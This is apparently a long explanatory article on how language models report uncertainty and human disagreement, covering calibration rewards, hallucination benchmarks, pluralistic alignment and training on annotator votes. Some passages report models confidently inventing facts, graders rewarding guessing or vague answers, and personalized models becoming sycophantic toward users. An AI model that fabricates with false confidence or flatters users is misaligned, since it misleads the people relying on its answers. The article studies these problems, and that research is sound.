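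When human ratings aren't available, DARC estimates disagreement by rewording each answer slightly and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. The size of these changes had a correlation of 0.65 with the spread of human ratings, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average score. Of the 100 prompts this method ranked as most divisive, 64 were also among the 100 that divided people most.

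Zou and colleagues had people rate the chosen answers on MT-Bench, a set of general chat prompts. Answers chosen by average score alone had a mean rating of 7.56, with a typical spread of 0.67 between raters. Answers chosen by DARC-ε had a higher mean, 8.08, and a smaller spread, 0.55, so agreement didn't come at the expense of quality. The improvement was largest where people had disagreed most. The paper gives two figures for the most divisive fifth of prompts, 0.72 and 1.04 points, possibly because its two breakdowns rank the prompts differently. But MT-Bench is mostly about everyday tasks, and a well-organized explanation can please everyone, unlike a yes or no on the car ban.

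Neither anchored reward models nor DARC makes a model report a split. Only the developer sees the spread in an anchored reward model, and training uses it only to decide which answers to reward. DARC can only choose from the answers in its pool. If those are a plain yes, a plain no and the stock paragraph, a strong preference for agreement will tend to select the paragraph, much as a neutrality instruction tends to produce it. Even if the pool includes a reply with figures, DARC doesn't check them. A reply saying that 80 percent of residents support the ban could win because the raters found it fair and clear, even if the true share was 60 percent.

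## Why the answer sounds certain

Sampling and optimization determine whether the model answers yes or no about the car ban, but not how certain the answer sounds. A model that answers yes could sound certain ("Yes, the city should close its center"), express uncertainty ("Probably yes, though it's a close call"), or report disagreement ("I'd close it, but many residents disagree").

A developer can change which answer the model gives and how certain it sounds separately. Raising the temperature gives more users a no, but that no sounds as firm as the yes did. Training the model to write "probably" softens the tone, but users still don't learn that four of the ten labelers voted no.

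*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports firm but changing answers like those Karpathy got about the invented person Orson Kovats. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The prompt asked for only a date, which left no room for "perhaps", but the model could have declined to answer.

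### Examples written without doubt

A labeler who writes an example answer has usually looked up the facts, so she has no reason to write "I think". Fine-tuning teaches the model her confident tone along with her facts, and the model then uses that tone for questions she never researched.

The model will face many such questions. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

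On the car question, each of the ten labelers is sure of their answer and writes in a firm tone that accurately reflects their own confidence. None of them is 60 percent sure, so none of their answers trains the model to write "probably", even though a firm yes describes the group poorly.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could correct the tone, but common ways of scoring answers reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 60 percent chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still earns more on average when that chance is only 1 percent.

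If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. For a penalty of c points, guessing pays only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent, a penalty of 3 at 75 percent and a penalty of 9 at 90 percent. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

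The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Two models might each be able to correctly answer 70 of 100 questions, with best guesses on the other 30 that are right one time in five. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that always guesses scores 76, and one that answers "I don't know" to those 30 scores 70. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guessing model's 24 errors reduce its score to 4, while the other model still scores 70.

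Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its grading guide an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They don't think that adding more tests for hallucination, the usual term for plausible false statements, will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They would rather change the main benchmarks and state the penalty for errors in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. An auditor could then vary the penalty and check whether the model abstains more often when it is higher.

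### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards usually applies right-or-wrong scoring directly, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed that reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model reason, answer, analyze its own uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

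correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model does best on average by stating its true probability of being right.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. Understating is just as costly, since a stated confidence of 0.2 also averages 0.20. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

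p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be honest about.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would earn about 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.07 on average. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

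They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
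|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was correct 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always stated 100 percent confidence. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

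Prompting helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The probabilities of the answer's tokens were also a poor substitute for stated confidence, with an error of 0.36, because the model had usually already chosen an answer during its reasoning.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On some of those datasets, the model gave contradictory answers on different attempts and assigned them confidences that added up to more than 1.

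### How often current models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25 percent.

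Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when the test came out in November 2025. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort shared the lowest rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4 percent. (Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers.) OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a rate of 54 percent in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

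These differences don't simply follow ability. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

The rate can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If the newer model had only become more reluctant to answer, its accuracy would probably have fallen, because some guesses are right. (All three OpenAI rates come from September reports. A new version of the test in October removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the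 Google models' 4 percent.)

Successive products differ in many ways, so these figures alone can't show which change mattered. Damani and colleagues provide better evidence that training is responsible, because they started from the same base model each time and changed the reward.

Artificial Analysis also includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the ranking and a low hallucination rate for another 5 percent. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly, one more guess raises its total score only if the guess has at least a 77 percent chance of being right. The scoring on this one prominent leaderboard is therefore close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted.

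### What graders prefer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes a question generator designed to avoid ambiguity, so the test has no questions like the car question. For questions without an answer key, developers depend on labelers, reward models and judge models to decide which answer is better, and therefore how an answer should sound.

Zhang and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of answers from the two datasets in which they had counted disagreements. The judge could pick a winner or call a tie, and the table shows how often it picked a winner.

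| Labelers' votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

On MultiPref, the judge was about as decisive when labelers disagreed about a pair of answers as when they agreed. The 0.7-point difference is well within the sampling error of about 5 points. On HelpSteer2, the judge was 7 points less decisive when labelers disagreed, which could also be chance. Like the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained, it was better at detecting that two answers were similarly good than at detecting that people disagreed about them.

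A judge's decisiveness affects which side wins, and some of its other tendencies affect tone. When a request was ambiguous, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94. In a small sample from WildBench, requests for clarification lost five of six comparisons. When both answers refused a request and labelers disagreed about which was better, the one stating plainly that the model couldn't comply lost 71 percent of the time. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid stating that it can't answer or needs more information.

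Models that stay neutral when answering a question can also take sides when judging other answers to it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable when answering. They also judged pairs of short essays, one for each side, and could declare a tie. On controversial questions, GPT-4o's share of neutral responses was 79 percentage points lower when judging than when answering, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 96 points lower. The differences for the other three models fell between these two.

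Some of this difference comes from the task. A judge can prefer one of two essays without endorsing its conclusion, and Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave a lot of weight to reasoning and presentation. When the judges scored each essay separately, the drop on controversial questions was smaller, between 46 and 68 points. The neutral answers also depended partly on the options offered, because GPT-4o often took a side when the researchers didn't list a neutral choice.

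The result still matters for training, where a judge model's verdicts often replace labelers' comparisons. A developer might ask a model about the car ban, get a balanced reply, and assume the model would also be a balanced judge. If the judge then picks the essay in favor of the ban every time, the model in training gets the same feedback it would get if all labelers preferred that essay.

Graders don't always reward firm answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that they also reward vague ones. The study paired answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-technology research, with vaguer rewrites that kept other features similar, and three people judged each pair. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The paper suggests that broad statements are harder to prove wrong, so training data penalizes them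 less. However, all four reward models learned from the same collection of data, so they aren't four independent tests.

In this study, a vague answer is one that makes many unspecific claims. "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt. An answer to the car question could be vague in the same way: "Car restrictions affect air quality, local business and accessibility in many important ways." It sounds authoritative without taking a position. A preference for vague answers is therefore compatible with a confident tone, and it gives a model no reason to state its uncertainty or report disagreement.

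Jargon, which can make an answer sound more expert than it is, had a similar effect. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, labelers had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the vague, wordy or jargon-filled answer was marked as worse. Across all the features they studied, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

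### When there is no correct answer

Using a calibration reward to reduce false confidence about the car ban requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. If the company uses the majority's yes as the correct answer, a model that says yes with a confidence of 1.0 gets the full point every time, while one that states 0.6 gets only 0.84. The reward would train the model to be certain about a question on which four in ten labelers disagreed with the majority.

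The company could instead check each answer against the vote of one labeler, drawn at random. The best stated confidence for yes is then 0.6, which earns 0.36 on average. Answering no earns at most 0.4², or 0.16, on average, so the model would still say yes every time. Its 0.6 would now describe how the ten labelers voted, and most of them had no doubt, whereas "I'm 60 percent sure the city should ban cars" expresses one answerer's doubt. To train the model to give users both shares in words, the company needs a reward that covers several answers at once.

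Kalai and colleagues' scoring has a similar limit. They define an error using only the prompt and the response, and they acknowledge that this leaves out cases that depend on other context, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. Adding "I don't know" as an option wouldn't settle the car question either. That answer would suggest that the model lacks some fact, but neighbors who know all the facts may still disagree.

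Parts of the question have checkable answers. A model could forecast a 30 percent chance that shops' takings will fall in the first year of a ban, and a developer could compare many such forecasts with what happened in cities that tried a ban. Calibration training works for those forecasts, but it can't train a model how confident to sound about whether cleaner air is worth a given loss of trade, because no later measurement will show that one side was right.

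## Choosing what a model should report when people disagree

If nobody can mark an answer to the car question right or wrong, a developer has to decide what a good answer should contain. The model could recommend a policy, set out the arguments, report how residents' opinions are split, or start from what the user cares about. These are different training targets, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

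*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the alternatives to a single answer. It calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The paper calls the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

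| Target | Name in the literature | An invented reply to the car question | What a developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best answer | None | "Yes, cleaner air and safer streets are worth the inconvenience." | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Range-of-views answer | Overton pluralism | The case for a ban, for a ban with exemptions, and for no ban | Whether every reasonable position appears |
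| Proportional answer | Distributional pluralism | "In a survey of 1,000 residents, 60 percent supported a ban." | Whether the shares match the survey |
| Answer fitted to the user's stated outlook | Steerable pluralism | "Since access matters most to you, a ban with exemptions would suit you better than a full ban." | Whether the reply follows from what she said |

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, write the proportional target as

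P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the reference group, the people whose opinions the model should match. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of the group that gives it. A model can meet this target by answering yes in 60 percent of its replies, which suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a resident who asks only once needs a reply that states the shares in words.

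### One best answer, and false balance

Someone who has to vote on the car ban tomorrow may want a recommendation more than a list of arguments. A single answer is also more accurate when the evidence supports one side. Presenting opposing views as equally credible despite that evidence is called false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, attributes it to writers who, wanting to be fair, let readers decide checkable facts as well as opinions.

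Models can also give several views where one answer would do. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they wanted models to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead set out several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. Both models date from 2024. GPT-4o sorted all the answers, including its own, into categories.

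*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that none drifted toward false balance when a user sounded skeptical. On climate, Llama roughly tripled its use of phrases asserting the scientific consensus, though its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker.

The car question has no such consensus to report. If the model recommends a ban to everyone, it applies one view of the value of clean air to people who hold other views. A developer can reduce this problem by having the model volunteer single answers only to questions that evidence can settle, and state its assumptions when a user asks for a recommendation. Agreement alone is not a reliable way to identify questions that evidence can settle, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as a correct answer under Sorensen and colleagues'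 definition.

### A range of views

An answer that presents a range of views gives the user reasons without pushing her toward a conclusion. It is also more consistent across users, since two residents who ask about the ban would read the same arguments instead of opposite recommendations.

Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support, with further limits for safety. A 5 percent cutoff would keep both main positions on the car ban, but it would drop a proposal backed by 4 percent of residents, even if they were the people who cannot walk far. A developer could make an exception for the people a policy affects most, but that requires another judgment about whose views matter.

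A list of views can also create false balance by giving a fringe position as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled with this. If the reply includes figures for public support, it is both a range-of-views answer and a proportional one.

### Proportions

A proportional answer is the easiest of the four to check on a contested question. If a model says that 80 percent of residents support the ban and a good survey found 60 percent, the model is wrong by 20 points, whether or not the ban is a good idea.

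Sorensen and colleagues warn, however, that a model matching a population would produce harmful views as often as people hold them. The danger is greater when the model gives each view in a matching share of its answers, because some users would then read an argument for a harmful view. A model can instead report how many people hold the view without arguing for it. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

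The shares also depend on the options in the survey. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example, in which 50 percent of people want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access. If a survey offered only yes and no, the 30 percent would have to choose, and support could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. The model should therefore say what people were asked. For many questions, nobody has run a survey, so the model has no shares to report.

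### An answer fitted to the user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of labelers like direct answers and 40 percent prefer caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40 percent poorly. Fitting answers to each user would improve them for the minority without making them worse for the majority.

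That argument works best for style. Gârbacea would freely personalize tone, format and level of detail but keep facts and safety information the same for everyone. Answers on value-laden topics such as the car ban fall in between, and personalizing them requires transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

The main worry is that an answer fitted to the user will simply flatter them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fitted models on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.33 points above the original Llama model, and one that also learned each person's preferences scored 5.78 points above it. Pooled training achieved about three quarters of that larger improvement.

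Both trained models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with and flattered users too much. Individual fitting wasn't the only cause, since the pooled model was more sycophantic too. People gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, so a user's approval is weak evidence that an answer has served her well.

Personalization can also change an answer without changing whom it favors. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of past conversations on and off, just before the midterm elections. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab post of the same title about the audit, reports outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Answers with memory on still differed significantly in structure from those with it off, and a test for endorsements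 alone would miss that difference.

Developers can reduce the risk of hidden flattery by using only what users choose to say about their outlook. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of asking people for their preferences at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for inferring them from sources such as demographics or chat history. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes a neutral answer followed by a menu of labeled political perspectives. It cites research in which both Democrats and Republicans liked neutral answers most, though Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse.

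Even an answer that fits the user well doesn't show them what other people think. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat personalization as a separate problem from representing disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues, however, count personalization as a use of steerable pluralism.

### Whose disagreement to report

Even a large group of hired labelers can split differently from the public if its makeup is different. Suppose a quarter of residents drive into the center, and 15 percent of them support the ban, compared with 75 percent of everyone else. Overall support is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 75, or 60 percent. If half of the labelers were drivers and each group's opinions stayed the same, support among labelers would be 45 percent, and most of them would oppose the ban.

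The choice of people also affects which models look best. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants talk with 21 models, often about values or controversies, and rate the replies. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, because rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so the rankings don't isolate differences of opinion.

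No single model would have satisfied most people. Among Americans, the most popular model had at most a 45 percent chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three others, compared with 25 percent if people chose at random. Letting only one group choose the model tended to leave other people worse off. A model chosen by a sample of 100 White Americans suited the population on average at least as well as one chosen by a representative sample, but it suited people who weren't White less well. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated, so they don't represent the world's public.

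Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, followed such differences into training. They collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives about 27 percent more than liberals. (These figures come from a statistical model of five-point ratings, so they probably describe odds, not distances on the scale.)

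The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on different groups' ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | 5.0 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants' | Black participants' | 4.7 points more emotionally aware |
| Women's | Men's | 3.4 points less toxic |

The choice of raters therefore had a measurable effect on the models, but the table doesn't show which group's model was better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments better than others'. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, so a developer can't assume that all conservatives or all women share one opinion.

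Ali and colleagues also found that training on every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than training on the majority's rating. They attribute this to preserving disagreement, but training on the average rating worked nearly as well (a reduction of 0.229 against 0.242), even though averaging also reduces each answer's ratings to one number. Much of the benefit may come from information about degree that a majority vote discards.

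A model can match the overall rate in a population and still be wrong about every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size support an option at rates of 80 and 20 percent, and a model reverses the two figures. Its overall estimate of 50 percent is correct, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points. Checking smaller groups requires more data, however. If 50 of 1,000 surveyed residents cannot walk far and they are evenly split, the standard error for that group is about 7 points.

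### Choosing the form of the answer

A developer can start by splitting a question into parts and deciding what kind of disagreement each part involves, much as OpenAI's Model Spec separates factual, personal and moral questions. If people would still disagree about a part after accepting the same facts, they disagree about values, or about taste if the choice mainly affects the person making it. If they disagree because they understood the words differently, the request is unclear.

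| Kind of question | Example | Reference group | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Would a ban make the center's air cleaner? | Researchers who study it | One answer, with any uncertainty |
| Value | Is cleaner air worth some lost trade? | The city's residents | Range of views, with shares if a good survey exists |
| Taste | Would I enjoy living on a car-free street? | The user | An answer fitted to what she says she likes |
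| Unclear request | Should we close the center? | None until the meaning is clear | A question back, or an answer that states its interpretation |

The reference group should be specific enough that someone else could repeat the survey, such as "adults living in the city in May 2026". On the factual parts, researchers' views should count for more than residents', but researchers have no special authority over how much clean air is worth. If researchers agree on a fact but the public is split, the model should give the researchers' answer and, where relevant, report the public's split separately.

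Fisher and colleagues point out that fixed rules of this kind are transparent and repeatable but rigid. People may classify the same question differently, as in Fisher and colleagues' example of whether human activity causes climate change. A developer can ask several people with different views to classify a sample of questions, then look closely at those they disagree on.

The procedure might produce this reply to the car question (the findings are invented): "A ban would very likely make the center's air cleaner, but its effect on shops is uncertain. In a May survey of 1,000 residents, 60 percent supported a ban, mostly for cleaner air and safer streets. The other 40 percent opposed it, many because some people cannot walk far. If you tell me what matters most to you, I can suggest which option fits." Without such a survey, the model should leave out the percentages and keep the reasons.

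## Training a model to state how opinion divides

Without a survey on a car ban, a model can only estimate how residents are split. Developers can train it to estimate well by scoring its estimates against people's votes.

### Scoring a stated share

Suppose the model states that a share q of the ten labelers supports the ban. The company draws one labeler at random, counts her yes as 1 or her no as 0, and applies the Brier rule, so the penalty is the squared difference between q and her vote. Six of the ten would say yes, which makes the average penalty

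0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The penalty averages 0.24 if the model states 60 percent, 0.25 if it states 50 percent and 0.40 if it claims that everyone supports the ban. The penalty is lowest when the model states the true share, and the company can train it on one vote at a time.

Small errors barely raise the average penalty, however. If the true share is 60 percent, stating 50 percent raises it by only 0.01, while the penalty for stating 60 percent is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on whose vote is drawn. It takes about 400 votes to distinguish the difference clearly from this noise, though the votes can come from many questions. Training on one random vote at a time adds the most noise where people disagree most, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh point out for cross-entropy.

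### Several answers in one reply

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the calibration reward for single answers to lists of answers, which could show a user both sides' shares. They call the method multi-answer reinforcement learning. The prompt tells the model to reason about several possibilities and then give exactly K different answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model earns a point for every correct answer on its list, and it loses the average Brier penalty across the list, which Puri and colleagues call the Multi-Brier score:

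reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × sum of (confidence − correct)²

As before, "correct" is 1 or 0 for each answer. A format rule cancels the whole reward if any answer repeats, so the model can't collect points for the same answer twice. If only one answer can be correct, the rule also cancels the reward when the confidences add up to more than 1.

To use this on the car question, the company could treat one randomly drawn labeler's vote as the correct answer. A reply that lists yes at 0.6 and no at 0.4 always includes that labeler's answer, so it earns the full point and loses 0.24 on average, for an average reward of 0.76. Listing yes at 1.0 and no at 0 averages only 0.60. If the company instead marked both answers correct because some labelers gave each, the best confidence would be 1.0 for both, and the model would learn nothing about the shares. K also has to be large enough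 to cover every position. If there are five positions and the model can list only three, the reward is highest when it lists the three most common.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with three answers per reply. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer, using ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and sampled it three times. The tasks were medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, HotPotQA questions with some of the necessary information removed, and programming problems. The table compares the two models before any reward for calibration was added.

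| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Modified HotPotQA | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Modified HotPotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Coding | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Coding | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

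The three-answer model found more correct answers on every task and used far fewer tokens, because it reasoned once instead of three times. (The paper defines the number of correct answers as a fraction of the set, but the coding figures go above 1, so it is probably a count.) On the medical cases, the three-answer model's first answer was right 42 percent of the time, less often than the one-answer model's. Simply asking the one-answer model for three diagnoses lowered its first-answer accuracy to the same level, so the three-answer format probably caused the drop.

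Adding the Multi-Brier term made the stated confidences more accurate. The calibration error of the first answer fell from 0.16 to 0.01 on the medical cases and from 0.54 to 0.37 on coding. On HotPotQA, it fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, while a model trained to give one answer with a calibrated confidence reached 0.13. The three-answer model's confidences tended to add up to 1, although its list included the correct answer less than 30 percent of the time. This would do less harm on a yes-or-no vote, where the shares should add up to 1. On a question with more positions than the model lists, it would inflate the share of each listed position.

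All three tasks have correct answers, so these results are more directly about uncertainty than disagreement. A model that gives a HotPotQA answer a 40 percent probability is missing a paragraph, and finding it would settle the question. Several programs can solve the same coding problem, and nobody disputes any of them.

### Rewards from people's votes

*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on real votes. Its main dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model writes a percentage for each option, and its reward rises as the percentages get closer to the share of votes each option received.

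Wu and colleagues measure how far a model's stated shares are from the actual votes using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of shares match and 1 when they don't overlap. For a 60–40 vote, stating 80–20 gives a distance of about 0.19, and stating 100–0 gives about 0.49. On ChaosNLI, the untrained model averaged 0.375. Rewarding it for the majority's label raised the distance to 0.477, while rewarding it for matching the votes lowered it to 0.181. The model trained on vote shares also picked the majority's label more often, 76.8 percent of the time compared with 69.9 percent for the model trained on majority labels.

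The improvement was much smaller on recordings of emotional speech, where the distance fell from 0.640 to 0.544. Those recordings have only 5 to 12 labels each, and the emotions in them may also be harder to judge.

The reward weights items with more disagreement more heavily. But according to the paper's formula, the training algorithm divides by the spread of rewards for each item, which cancels nearly all of the weight unless labelers are almost unanimous. The slightly better result with the weight (0.181, against 0.192 without it) may therefore have another cause.

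This reward works poorly when a developer has few votes per question. Suppose people split 60–40 in favor of the car ban, and the developer compares the model's percentages with one random vote. The Jensen–Shannon distance averages 0.54 if the model states 60–40, but only 0.40 if it states that everyone supports the ban, so the model would learn to report unanimous support instead of the split. The Brier rule avoids this problem.

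### How well models predict disagreement

Models may be able to predict, to some extent, how people disagree without special training. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models predict how annotators had voted on hate speech, on three kinds of emotion, and on which of two chatbot answers in HelpSteer2 was more helpful. The 60 setups used models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and varied how the models reasoned, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the models stated the share of annotators choosing each option or gave multiple answers for the researchers to count.

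On close votes, models that had learned to reason through verifiable rewards beat comparable chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. On close HelpSteer2 votes, step-by-step reasoning reduced the chat models' average error from 27 percentage points to 20, while the models trained on verifiable rewards had an error of 24. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases in which the two kinds of model differed. They found that the models trained on verifiable rewards usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took more account of annotators' different backgrounds.

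Neither kind did well on these close votes. The models too often predicted a lopsided split. The minority was always between a third and a half of the annotators, so answering "50 percent" every time would never have been off by more than 17 points. Averaged across model sizes, the models' error was at least 19 points on every dataset, with every way of reasoning.

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of items with human votes. ModernBERT had an error of only 9 points on close HelpSteer2 votes. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, its predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the real disagreement (0.003), so it may have predicted a fairly even split for nearly everything. DeBERTa's results on hate speech are more convincing, with a correlation of 0.55 on a random sample, compared with 0.46 for the best chat model.

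*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition, Learning with Disagreements, that was also based on training on votes. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. In one task they predicted the share of annotators who gave each label, and in the other they predicted each annotator's own label.

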